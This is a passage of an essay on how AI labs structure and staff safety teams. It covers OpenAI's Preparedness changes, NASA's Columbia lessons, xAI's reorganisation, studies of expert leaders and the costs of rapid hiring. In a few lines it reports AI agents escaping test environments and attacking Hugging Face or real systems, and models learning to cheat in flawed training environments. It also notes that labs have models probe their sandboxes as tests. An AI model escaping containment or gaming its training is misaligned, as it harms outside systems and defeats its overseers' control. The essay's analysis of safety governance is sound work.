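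The next change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August and said that its leaders for the different risks reported to Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial. Neither side disputes that different senior people now lead work on different risks.

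The two accounts could describe quite different arrangements. If the cyber lead works in a product team and reports to its manager, OpenAI has embedded its specialists, and the table's warnings about pay and priorities apply. If the lead reports to Jain, as the company says, OpenAI has something closer to a single safety team inside research, organised by subject. Jain can then compare risks across subjects and move people between them, although she still answers to a research executive. An outsider can't tell which arrangement OpenAI has without seeing who reviews the leads' work and who controls their computing power.

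OpenAI also has a body that could combine the results. In 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired. She left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If she was still chair, the person best placed to see every risk left in the same month that OpenAI changed the structure beneath her.

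### Early influence or independence

Chen justified integration by telling staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He told Wired he wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended the later changes in similar terms, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The argument is serious because a team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can do little except approve or obstruct it, and shorter release cycles make this worse.

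Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's July article. Chen is describing the months of training, when closeness to the researchers helps, while the critics are worried about the last days before a launch, when the evidence is ambiguous and someone has to tell the head of research that her model should wait. Glaese is now responsible for both developing models and finding reasons not to release them. Her background in alignment should help her understand the warnings, but she still has to weigh them against her responsibility for building models.

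The merger may have changed little in the formal decision process. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, whichever team the testers belong to. But the group can only weigh the evidence it receives, and the testers' managers influence how much time and computing power a test gets, how firmly the write-up states a worrying result, and whose career benefits from finding one.

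OpenAI slowed its next model over cyber risks in August, weeks after the merger, so integration didn't remove its ability to stop. But one case is little basis for predicting how the arrangement will work when the evidence of risk is weaker or a rival is about to launch.

### NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident

The best-documented study of this problem is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. On re-entry, hot gas got in through the damage, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. The report concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

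Much of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's criticism concerned how NASA funded safety. NASA's safety offices depended on money from the programmes they oversaw, and a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but never gave it that authority, and the programmes continued to fund safety staff elsewhere. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and the Board found the same problem in 2003.

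NASA had tried both central and dispersed teams. The Kennedy Space Center had moved its safety staff into the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight, making them more dependent on the shuttle programme. The Board feared that quality inspectors there would become too "familiar" with the work they were checking. The Johnson Space Center had a central safety organisation with its own director and an independent assessment office. But one of its division chiefs also represented the shuttle programme and headquarters at important points, so he gave supposedly independent assessments of his own activities. A central team can therefore lose its independence if the lab also gives its leader a job in the programme she is checking.

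Nobody in the shuttle programme's management was responsible for putting all the risks together. From 2001, NASA no longer required Boeing, the contractor that analysed hazards, to consider the shuttle as a whole, so Boeing's engineers studied individual subsystems. A lab could have the same gap if its cyber and biology leads write separate reports.

Chen could also find support in the Board's report. The investigators found that the engineers who studied the safety of the whole system were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. In meetings, safety staff often faced people with more information and better means of analysis. Safety staff were largely silent during Columbia's last flight. A separate team of engineers had the right expertise, but it had a vague charter and little direct contact with the mission's managers. The team wanted photographs of the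 wing. When managers refused, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. A lab does much the same if it asks its testers to prove a model is dangerous but won't give them the computing power to find out.

The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers, which would set the technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions. It would also analyse hazards across the whole system and verify readiness for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, told Warwick of Flight International, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

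The Board's models included the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The same engineers are responsible for the Navy's technical requirements and for safety, but they do not run the budget or timetable. Senior headquarters staff rotate through field posts to keep up with the work. The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Military and commercial launches can differ in many other ways, so the checking may explain only part of that gap.

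### Where the comparison with NASA fails

An independent authority over technical requirements needs engineers to agree on what those requirements are. The space shuttle had detailed specifications, so exceptions were easy to recognise, even when managers granted them too readily. AI labs write their own thresholds, revise them often, and disagree about what test result would show that a model is safe. An independent authority in a lab would spend much of its time deciding what the rules should be, which would give executives more room to argue with it.

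Keeping safety staff in a separate office also does more harm at an AI lab than it did in the space shuttle program. The shuttle flew a few times a year and its basic design dated from the 1970s, so an engineer in a separate office could keep up with it. AI models change faster, and a tester who spends six months away from the people training them may be an expert on a system that is no longer used. This strengthens the case for putting testers near researchers, but not for letting researchers control the testers' pay.

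NASA headquarters could in principle pay for an authority that had no stake in the date of a particular flight. But a lab's chief executive usually wants the launch as much as the head of research does, so a safety leader who reports to the chief executive is less independent than the Board's authority would have been. The nearest equivalent in a company is a safety leader with a direct line to the board of directors and a budget that executives can't cut in the middle of a launch.

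The Board's findings are good evidence that dependence on a programme's money can weaken safety staff, but much weaker evidence for any particular organisation chart. The investigators knew how the flight had ended when they looked for weaknesses, and they chose comparison organisations with good safety records. Other organisations may have avoided disaster with dependent safety staff, or suffered one despite having independent staff. According to the executive summary that Spaceflight Now published, the Board described the attributes of a safer organisation but did not prescribe its detailed form.

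### xAI and the claim that everyone owns safety

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest recent example of a lab that appears to have dropped its separate team. Norman Mu, who led the safety team for its reasoning models, announced his departure on X in February 2026. He listed the team's milestones as the company's first official risk management framework, its first model cards (published descriptions of a model and its safety tests) and its first rounds of safety training. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led both research and safety, left in the same week, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported for Fortune.

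Musk then presented a new structure with four areas, none of them safety: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, image and video generation, and a project to build software companies run by AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

A former employee told The Verge that xAI had let its safety team go, leaving little review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said (Field, 2026, *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). A second said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review. Musk replied that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), a repost of a news report.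 He had earlier said the reorganisation was meant "to improve speed of execution" and "required parting ways with some people". eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* notes that he didn't specify who had left voluntarily.

The accusations are serious, but they come from two anonymous people who had both left before the restructuring and so could not have seen how the new structure worked. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and several other articles repeat what the same two people told The Verge, so they add no independent confirmation. It is easier to verify that Musk's chart had no box for safety, but that doesn't prove that nobody at xAI worked on it, since people inside the Grok team could have been doing so.

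The loss of the team also can't easily explain Grok's best-known failures. Nolan notes that the chatbot praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, and that sexualised images it had made of real people without their consent flooded X late that year. Both happened before Mu announced his departure. One of The Verge's sources blamed Grok's turn towards sexual content partly on the team's removal, but he didn't say when the team was removed. Either xAI had already greatly weakened the team before these failures, or the team was in place and couldn't prevent them, which would be a warning about safety teams that lack authority.

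Musk's principle has a good precedent in the Navy's reactor programme, which also makes engineers responsible for safety. But the Navy assigns that responsibility to particular people, gives them authority over the requirements and keeps them independent of the schedule. NASA also said its programme managers were responsible for safety, but the Board found that they balanced it against cost and schedule. If no one is specifically responsible, each engineer is in the same position as Darley and Latané's students, who were less likely to report an emergency when they believed others had heard it too.

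It isn't clear that xAI gained the speed it wanted either. The first of The Verge's sources said the company iterated quickly but never moved ahead of its rivals. He recalled that leaders disagreed about which features to build and that infighting sometimes stalled progress. He also said many decisions about what to ship were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The disagreements were about products, so having fewer safety staff would not have settled them.

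### When each arrangement fits

For a lab with thousands of employees and several dangerous abilities to track, the best default is probably a central team whose specialists spend much of their time among the researchers. The head of safety hires, pays and promotes them, and they have their own computing power, so a late training run can't use up what they need to test it. They can rotate every year or so, as the Navy's staff do, so they are less likely to become too close to the people they check. No lab has publicly tested this combination, which draws on persuasive points from both Chen and his critics. It costs more because some specialists will wait for work while others have too much.

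A purely central team suits a lab with many products and fairly long release cycles, especially if its executives have strong incentives to ship. The clearest sign of trouble is that the team keeps getting models late. If it first tests each model after training has finished, its advice can affect the launch but will have little effect on the model itself. Another sign is a growing backlog of recommendations that nobody has accepted or rejected. The Next Web similarly notes that central functions can become places where warnings are filed but not acted on.

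Putting the safety team inside research makes more sense when models change every week and the best tests need deep access to them. In that case, the head of research should have no personal launch target, and the safety leader should be able to reach the chief executive and the board without going through the head of research. The arrangement is failing if testers keep getting pulled onto work that makes the model more capable, or if findings become milder between the first draft and the version that executives read. Another bad sign is that nobody can remember when a safety objection last changed a training plan.

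Embedding specialists by risk works best when the risks are separate, each needs its own expertise, and one person is still responsible for assessing the combined risk. Before relying on this arrangement, a lab could take a past incident that crossed several areas and ask who would be responsible for it now. The July attack on Hugging Face is a good candidate because it involved both hacking skill and agents escaping from a test. If the cyber lead and the lead for AI self-improvement each name the other, the lab has a gap. Two other warning signs are teams using different standards of proof and specialists having their performance reviewed by the managers of the products they assess.

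Moving a safety team within the company carries its own risk. Shortly before Columbia's last flight, Boeing moved the work of estimating debris damage from California to Houston. NASA had predicted that few of the experienced engineers would relocate and that flights would become riskier as a result, so it had drawn up a plan to train their replacements. Boeing hadn't finished the training when the new engineers used a computer model to assess a piece of foam 400 times larger than anything the model was designed for, without asking their more experienced colleagues for help. A lab that reorganises can reduce this danger by having the old and new owners of the safety work side by side through at least one model launch. This is difficult if the old owner resigns within days of the announcement.

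A company of perhaps thirty people whose models are far below any dangerous threshold can reasonably go without a separate safety team, since everyone can see what everyone else is doing. That choice is hard to defend at a lab near the frontier. Such a lab can quickly check whether safety is everyone's job by asking five engineers to name the person who last tested whether the current model helps with cyberattacks, and to say where that person wrote down the result.

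## Choosing who leads the safety team

The leader's background affects how fast a safety team can work, wherever the lab puts the team. A leader may bring technical expertise in the risks, experience building teams, or credibility with decision-makers, but few candidates have all three.

Expertise saves time when the evidence is unclear. In the earlier example, a model solved 18 of 40 cyber tasks five days before launch. A head of safety who had run such tests herself would immediately ask which tools the model had and how it had failed the other 22. A head without that background would have to ask the evaluation lead, wait for a reply, and then ask someone else whether the reply makes sense. If each exchange takes half a day, six of them take three of the five days. An expert can also tell a strong evaluator from one who merely interviews well, and good specialists may be more willing to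 join a team whose leader understands their work.

Experience of building teams helps a leader most in setting priorities. When three evaluations need the same computing power and only two can run this week, the leader has to choose, explain the choice to the team whose evaluation is delayed, and keep to the decision. A strong researcher who has never managed people may keep reopening the question, or run the most interesting evaluation herself while the others wait.

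The safety head's standing affects how quickly a lab's leaders take a warning seriously. A chief executive who trusts the head of safety may hold a launch after a ten-minute call. Without that trust, the chief executive will ask for a second opinion, and the lab may learn nothing new about the model while waiting for it.

### Hospitals led by doctors

Much of the research on expert leaders concerns hospitals, because some are run by doctors and others by professional managers. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) took the 100 highest-scoring US hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) from a 2009 US News and World Report ranking. She then checked whether each chief executive had trained as a doctor. The three lists gave 300 posts, although some hospitals appeared on more than one.

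Doctors held 51 of the 100 posts in cancer, 37 in heart care and 34 in digestive disorders. Their hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Doctors also led 16 of the 21 hospitals on the magazine's "Honor Roll" of the best all-round institutions.

The gap is large but explains little of the difference between hospitals. In cancer care, whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. The manager-led cancer hospitals had scores similar to one another, while the scores of the doctor-led ones varied widely, so a group of outstanding hospitals probably raised the doctors' average. Goodall checked whether a few such hospitals were producing the result, and it held both when she used ranks instead of scores and when she kept only hospitals that appeared on a single list.

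Goodall did not claim that the doctors caused the higher scores. Doctors may prefer to run top hospitals, which may also prefer to hire them. The index also drew on a survey of specialists' opinions, so a hospital's prestige could both raise its score and attract a distinguished doctor to run it.

Later studies reach different results, and the choice of outcome seems to matter. *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* used the US News ranking for 2022–2023 and found the same pattern as Goodall. Doctors led 118 of the 546 institutions in the study, and the odds of a higher ranking were 1.59 times as high for those institutions as for the rest.

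*Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (2022), by See, Shreve and colleagues, looked instead at safety grades and patient surveys. Among the 1,824 hospitals graded from A to F by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospital safety, having a doctor in charge made no statistically significant difference to the grade. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.03 in spring 2019 and 1.23 that autumn. Patients seemed more willing to recommend doctor-led hospitals, with an odds ratio of 1.70, but this fell to 1.38 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.93) after adjustment for size, ownership, region and teaching status. That range includes both no effect and a substantial benefit, so the study did not find an effect but does not prove that none exists.

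*Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact* also found no significant difference in the safety grades of academic hospitals, even when the chief executive had degrees in both medicine and business. One explanation it offers is that a hospital may be too large and complex for one person's expertise to show up in its results.

Having doctors in charge of hospitals therefore seems to be linked more reliably to high rankings than to good safety grades. An AI lab should give more weight to the safety grades, which weakens the case for expert leaders.

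*Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024) reviews eight studies and is more favourable to doctors. Four studies favoured them, one went against them, one found no difference and two had mixed results. The study that went against them ranked hospitals by web presence, a poor measure of care. All eight compared hospitals at a single point in time, so none could show whether a hospital improved after a doctor took over.

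One of the mixed results came from Germany, where doctor-led hospitals did worse financially. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* discusses research suggesting that doctors manage money less well when they take on a management role without training, so expertise may not make up for a lack of management experience.

Even a firm result from hospitals would be an imperfect guide for a lab. A hospital's chief executive runs the whole organisation, while a head of safety runs one part of a lab and needs other executives to act on her advice. Goodall also treated anyone with a medical degree as an expert, so a dermatologist running a cancer hospital would have qualified. By that standard, almost any machine-learning researcher would be qualified to lead a safety team, and the hospital studies don't show whether she should also know about pathogens or cyberattacks.

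### Bosses who know the job

In *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017) studied ordinary supervisors, whose position is closer to that of a team leader in a lab. About 27,000 young American workers, surveyed from 1979 to 1988, rated their supervisors' competence on a four-point scale. Each extra point went with about 0.3 points more job satisfaction, also on a four-point scale, so workers with the best-rated bosses were almost a full point more satisfied than those with the worst-rated.

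Cheerful people might like both their jobs and their bosses, so the researchers followed the same workers over time, and the figure fell to about 0.23. Among people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, it fell to 0.12, which is about 40% of the original association but still well beyond what chance would explain. The researchers acknowledge that passing moods could account for some of what remains.

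In a British survey in 2000, about 1,600 workers reported whether their supervisor could do their job and whether she knew her own. Both were associated with higher satisfaction, but when the researchers considered them together, knowing her own job had about five times the weight. This suggests that a lab's head of safety needs to be good at leading evaluators but doesn't need to be the best evaluator herself. Leading them may still take a fair amount of technical knowledge.

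The study measured satisfaction, not speed or coherence. But satisfaction helps predict who will quit, and a safety team that loses a specialist in the middle of an evaluation may be delayed by weeks. Workers with competent supervisors were also more likely to say they had the chance to do what they did best. This is consistent with competent supervisors assigning work well, but it does not show that their teams finish sooner.

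### The heads of Preparedness at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads between late 2023 and the summer of 2026. The first, Aleksander Mądry, was a professor on leave from MIT, where he had directed a centre for deployable machine learning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person at OpenAI in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". In May 2024 he became an original member of the Safety and Security Committee, alongside Altman and other directors. In July OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly.

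Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard four years earlier, managed the daily work. In April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that three weeks before he had become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. He wrote that he had moved into management in 2009 and had not contributed code for 11 years. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

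That December the company advertised for a new head of preparedness at a base salary of up to $555,000 a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would take the job. According to Mint's *Things to move fast* (2026), Scandinaro had spent nine months on Anthropic's technical staff, after more than two years as a product manager at Google DeepMind. The Next Web reported that by August, when OpenAI was denying that it had disbanded the team, he had moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

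| Period | Named head of Preparedness | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | 7 |
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 8 |
| Late March 2025 to early February 2026 | None | 10 |
| Early February to end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | 6 |
| August to late October 2026 | None announced | 3 |

By this count, the team had a named head for 21 of 34 months (62%), and heads served an average of seven months. The dates are approximate. The Next Web reports that Scandinaro held the job for around five months, and the last row is correct only if OpenAI has not filled the post without announcing it. It may have done so, since it did not announce Mądry's removal or Candela's move when they happened.

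The count doesn't show that work slowed while the post was empty. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which Candela had helped prepare, about three weeks into the first gap. About a week into the second gap, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Much of the groundwork must have been done earlier in both cases, so neither gap clearly shows what a team can do without a head.

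Speed can also be a misleading measure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions weren't "very fair". If the report was right, testing sped up around the time the team lost its leader, and few people would call that a success for either the old or the new arrangement.

Other people may have done the head of Preparedness's job while the post was vacant. Johannes Heidecke ran Safety Systems for two years from 2024, and his work covered preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web's July article. He had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, so someone who knew the company well was in place throughout the first vacancy. He stayed in his role more than three times as long as the average head of Preparedness. But he left in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging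 Face, so his two years in the job did not prevent a serious failure, though it is unclear how far he was responsible for the test environment.

Long vacancies also occur in jobs unrelated to safety. OpenAI's communications chief left in January 2026, and her permanent replacement was due to start in early December, according to UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI* (2026). The replacement had turned the job down when OpenAI first offered it to her in the spring. OpenAI lost many other executives that year. A long vacancy may mean that the company doesn't value the job, that it is being choosy, or that its preferred candidate said no.

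OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness were a professor, a long-serving manager and a recruit from a rival, and all of them left the post within nine months. They left for different reasons, some of them unknown. But their different backgrounds, more than the gaps between appointments, make it harder to believe that OpenAI only needed to find a better candidate. The post may have had too little authority, or the company may have reorganised too often for anyone to settle into it.

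### Fixed terms and permanent posts

OpenAI rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group in one-year terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this balances "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". Heads of Preparedness lasted seven months on average, which is shorter than one of these terms.

Rotating the chair has advantages in a field that changes quickly. A new chair may see that an old test no longer measures anything useful, while its designer may keep defending it. The new chair has also had less time to grow close to the people whose models she reviews. If several people have held the job, a resignation disrupts the lab less.

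A one-year term is short, however. If a new leader needs three months to learn the job, and colleagues start waiting for her successor two months before she leaves, she is fully effective for seven months out of twelve, or 58% of her term. In a three-year term, she would be fully effective for 31 months out of 36, or 86%. The three months and two months are guesses, but any fixed amount of time lost to changing leaders takes up a larger share of a shorter term.

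Annual appointment also gives executives a quiet way to remove a chair who obstructs them. If they dislike her advice, they can let her term run out instead of dismissing her.

A permanent head avoids some of this, but her technical knowledge can become outdated. Candela went 11 years without contributing code, which shows how easily a manager loses touch with technical work, though it isn't evidence that he did the job badly. A head of safety could keep her knowledge current by running part of one evaluation herself every few months, as long as she doesn't also judge the result.

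Rotation works better for a review committee than for the head of a team. Committee members mostly weigh evidence that other people have gathered, and a lab can stagger their terms so that some experienced members always remain. The head has to hire people, plan work that lasts more than a year, and earn the trust of executives. It seems reasonable to give her a term of about three years, have her overlap with her successor for a month, and require the board's consent to remove her early. No lab has published a test of such a term.

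### An outside expert or an insider with influence

Scandinaro's appointment shows the advantages and risks of hiring an outsider. Someone from a rival lab knows another way of doing the work and has no past decisions to defend, but they arrive without allies, so their standing depends on whoever hired them. Altman publicly called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere" and promised to work with him very closely. Either Altman's support did not extend to keeping the post as it was, or he showed it by giving Scandinaro a different problem that OpenAI considered more urgent.

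An outsider may also have trouble getting resources. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reports that, at about the time Scandinaro joined, people familiar with OpenAI described researchers competing for computing credits and executive approval. They were describing research in general, not Preparedness, and Mark Chen denied that the company was neglecting long-term work. Still, if safety evaluations depend on the same approvals, a newcomer who doesn't know which executive to ask will wait longer for a test run than a less expert veteran who does.

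Mądry is now a good example of an insider. He left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform companies, and on 19 October he announced his return, writing that "we’ve since entered a different regime of AI progress". La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him back to work on the pace and implications of that progress and how they should affect strategy. Altman publicly thanked him for accepting, and few people in safety work start a job with that much visible support.

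But Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) noted that neither Mądry nor Pachocki gave him a formal title. Unlike the imaginary head of biology testing, who had to answer for launches she couldn't stop, he may be able to influence a launch without having to answer for it. If he advised going ahead and the model then caused harm, the board might struggle to say what he had been responsible for. His first spell at the company also suggests that standing can disappear quickly, since he lost the Preparedness post two months after joining a committee that included the chief executive.

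The research only slightly supports preferring insiders. In a 1990 survey of about 6,000 young American workers, Artz and colleagues found that people whose supervisor had risen through the company were 0.04 points more satisfied on a four-point scale, but chance could plausibly explain a gap that small.

An insider is probably the better choice when a lab's procedures are sound and the main difficulty is getting executives to follow them. An outsider makes more sense after a serious failure, particularly if every senior insider approved the practices that failed. She should have a deputy who knows the company well, and executives should put in writing which decisions she can make before she starts, while they are still keen to recruit her.

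If no candidate has all three qualities, technical judgement is probably the one to insist on. A capable deputy can run the hiring and the timetable, as Patwardhan ran the daily work under Candela, and a board can grant formal authority. But a head who can't judge the evidence has to decide which of her experts to believe, and that also takes some expertise. This advice is based more on how the work is done than on the hospital studies, and it becomes less convincing as the team grows. The head of a team of several hundred will spend most of her time on people and budgets, so a lab might reasonably choose an excellent manager with strong technical deputies.

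### Questions before an appointment

An interview that asks for opinions about AI risk will mostly find people who talk well about AI risk. It is better to give the candidate some of the work. The lab could hand her an old evaluation report with a known flaw, such as a model that scored badly because the testers gave it poor tools, and see whether she finds the flaw and what she would run next. Other useful questions are:

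- Which of our main risks do you understand least, and whose judgement would you rely on?
- When did you last argue for a delay that turned out to be unnecessary, and what did you change afterwards?
- Which strong specialists have you hired, and what would the ones who left say about working for you?
- What evidence would persuade you to release a model that your own team wanted to hold?

The second and fourth questions matter because people soon stop listening to a head of safety who objects to everything. The first should reveal whether a candidate would spend the whole budget on her own specialty.

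The candidate should question the company just as closely, and should ask for documents where she can:

- How long did each of the last three people in this job stay, and may I speak to them?
- Which decisions can I make without anyone's permission, and who can overrule me?
- How much computing power will I control, and can anyone take it back during a launch?
- Who can remove me or change my job, and would the board hear about it first?
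- When did my predecessor's advice last delay a release?

A company that can't answer the last question may have had no dangerous models, or a head of safety whom nobody listened to. The candidate can find out which by asking to see the last three recommendations that executives rejected and the executives' reasons.

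## Growing the team quickly without losing output

A new head of safety at a fast-growing lab will probably have money to hire before she has anyone free to train new staff. For the first few months, the larger team may get no more done than the small one did.

### Why adding people can slow the work

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Somebody has to divide the work again, which disrupts the people already doing it. Experienced staff have to stop to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

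The time needed to keep people informed can grow much faster than the team. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a team of 20 has 190 and a team of 60 has 1,770. If each pair needed five minutes a week to keep up with each other, each person would spend about an hour and a half a week on this in the smaller team and almost five hours in the larger one.

A lab can avoid most of the extra communication in a growing team because few people need to talk to everyone. Six groups of ten, each with one contact who talks to the other groups' contacts, have 285 links in total. But news of a problem that affects two groups travels more slowly, because the evaluator who finds it has to go through both groups' contacts.

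Brooks admitted that his law was a gross oversimplification. The 1995 edition of his book discusses simulations by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, which suggested that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. New staff do less harm if they arrive early and the work divides easily. A lab can give a new cyber test to new people without much trouble, but extra authors are unlikely to speed up a risk report due in a few days.

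The economist Edith Penrose described a similar limit on whole companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). To expand, a company needs managers who know it well and are used to working together. New managers can only get that experience by working with the existing ones, who have less time for other things while they teach.

Penrose's limit is on how fast a company can grow, not how large it can become, since each group of trained people can help train the next. If every experienced evaluator can train one newcomer at a time, and training takes six months, a team of 20 could reach 40 in six months and 80 in a year, which is fast by most standards. If a lab hires faster than that, nobody will have time to teach some of the recruits.

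### Twenty experienced staff and forty recruits

As an illustration, suppose 20 experienced evaluators each produce one unit of work per quarter, and 40 recruits join on the same day. Suppose also that for the first three months, each recruit takes up a quarter of an experienced person's time and produces a quarter of normal output. The team then produces 20 − 10 + 10 = 20 units that quarter, the same as before, while the lab pays 60 people instead of 20.

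Suppose that over the next three months each recruit needs half as much help as before and produces half of normal output. The team's total output rises to 20 − 5 + 20 = 35. Training ends after six months, and the team then produces 60 units a quarter. The table compares this with a lab that hires the same 40 people ten at a time, at the start of each quarter, and has the original 20 do all the training.

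| Months | Team output, 40 at once | Team output, groups of ten | Original staff's own output, 40 at once | Original staff's own output, groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 4–6 | 35 | 23.75 | 15 | 16.25 |
| 7–9 | 60 | 33.75 | 20 | 16.25 |
| 10–12 | 60 | 43.75 | 20 | 16.25 |
| 13–15 | 60 | 53.75 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 16–18 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Hiring in groups produces less overall than hiring everyone at once, 235 units over 18 months compared with 295. But the original staff never lose more than about a fifth of their own output, whereas a single large intake halves it at first. If a worrying model needs testing in the second month and only experienced people can test it, the lab that hired in groups has 17.5 units of their work available, and the lab that hired everyone at once has 10.

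The example also favors the large intake because it assumes that one person can train two recruits as quickly as two people can train one. If crowding made training take twice as long, the large intake would produce 230 units in 18 months, slightly fewer than the groups of ten. A lab that expects a quiet six months could still reasonably hire everyone at once. Few frontier labs can count on that, so hiring in groups is usually safer, and the groups can get bigger once the early recruits are able to teach.

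### Hiring, reassignment, contractors and automated evaluation

A lab can also add capacity by moving its own staff, paying outsiders or automating some of the tests. All of these still need experienced people's time.

Hiring is the best way to get knowledge the company lacks. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse of its models in areas such as nuclear weapons, explosives and fraud, according to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). An expert on explosives may know more about the danger than anyone else at the lab, but at first she won't know how to run a test there or whom to ask.

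A lab can reduce the risk of a poor hire by working with people before offering them jobs. When Anthropic set up a safeguards research team, it planned to run some projects through its own fellows programme and MATS, which pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors. However, mentoring draws on the same scarce staff time as training a recruit.

A good safety record may also attract applicants. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that many recruits joined because the company was known for a particular responsible practice. thezvi notes that candidates who want to fit in have a reason to say this. Labs can also hire experienced evaluators from one another, which saves the new employer some training but doesn't increase the total number of evaluators in the industry.

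Staff who move from elsewhere in the company already know its systems and many of its people. They may not know much about pathogens or cyberattacks, and their old teams have to do without them.

Contractors suit short jobs that need a rare skill, such as having a virologist grade a model's answers. The lab still has to define the job, arrange secure access and check the result, and it loses much of what the contractor learned when the contract ends. Outside testing can also create work. After Claude models got into real computer systems from a test environment that an outside company had set up incorrectly, Anthropic wrote practices covering isolation, scope and monitoring. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The lab's staff have to keep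 those practices up to date and check that partners follow them.

Automation can add the most labour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). That figure covers far more than safety, and an agent-workday isn't necessarily worth a person's day. But agents suit some safety tests well because they can attack a system more persistently than people could. OpenAI, for example, continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its sealed systems, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

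Anthropic's experience shows the limits of automation. Its models learn partly by doing tasks in training environments, and a badly designed environment can teach a model to cheat. The company built automated checks of every environment, but a person had to judge each one that the checks flagged. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them or fix their faults. In April Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

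Suppose a lab makes 1,000 environments a week, an automated check flags 100 of them, and a person needs two hours to judge each flagged one. That is 200 hours of review a week, or five full-time reviewers. If agents help the lab make 3,000 a week, it needs 15 reviewers whose judgement it trusts. Tired reviewers can keep up by dismissing more warnings, which looks like higher output.

| Way to add capacity | Works best for | What experienced staff must do | Main weakness |
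|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Expertise the lab lacks, and lasting growth | Interview and train for months | Slow, and costly just before a launch |
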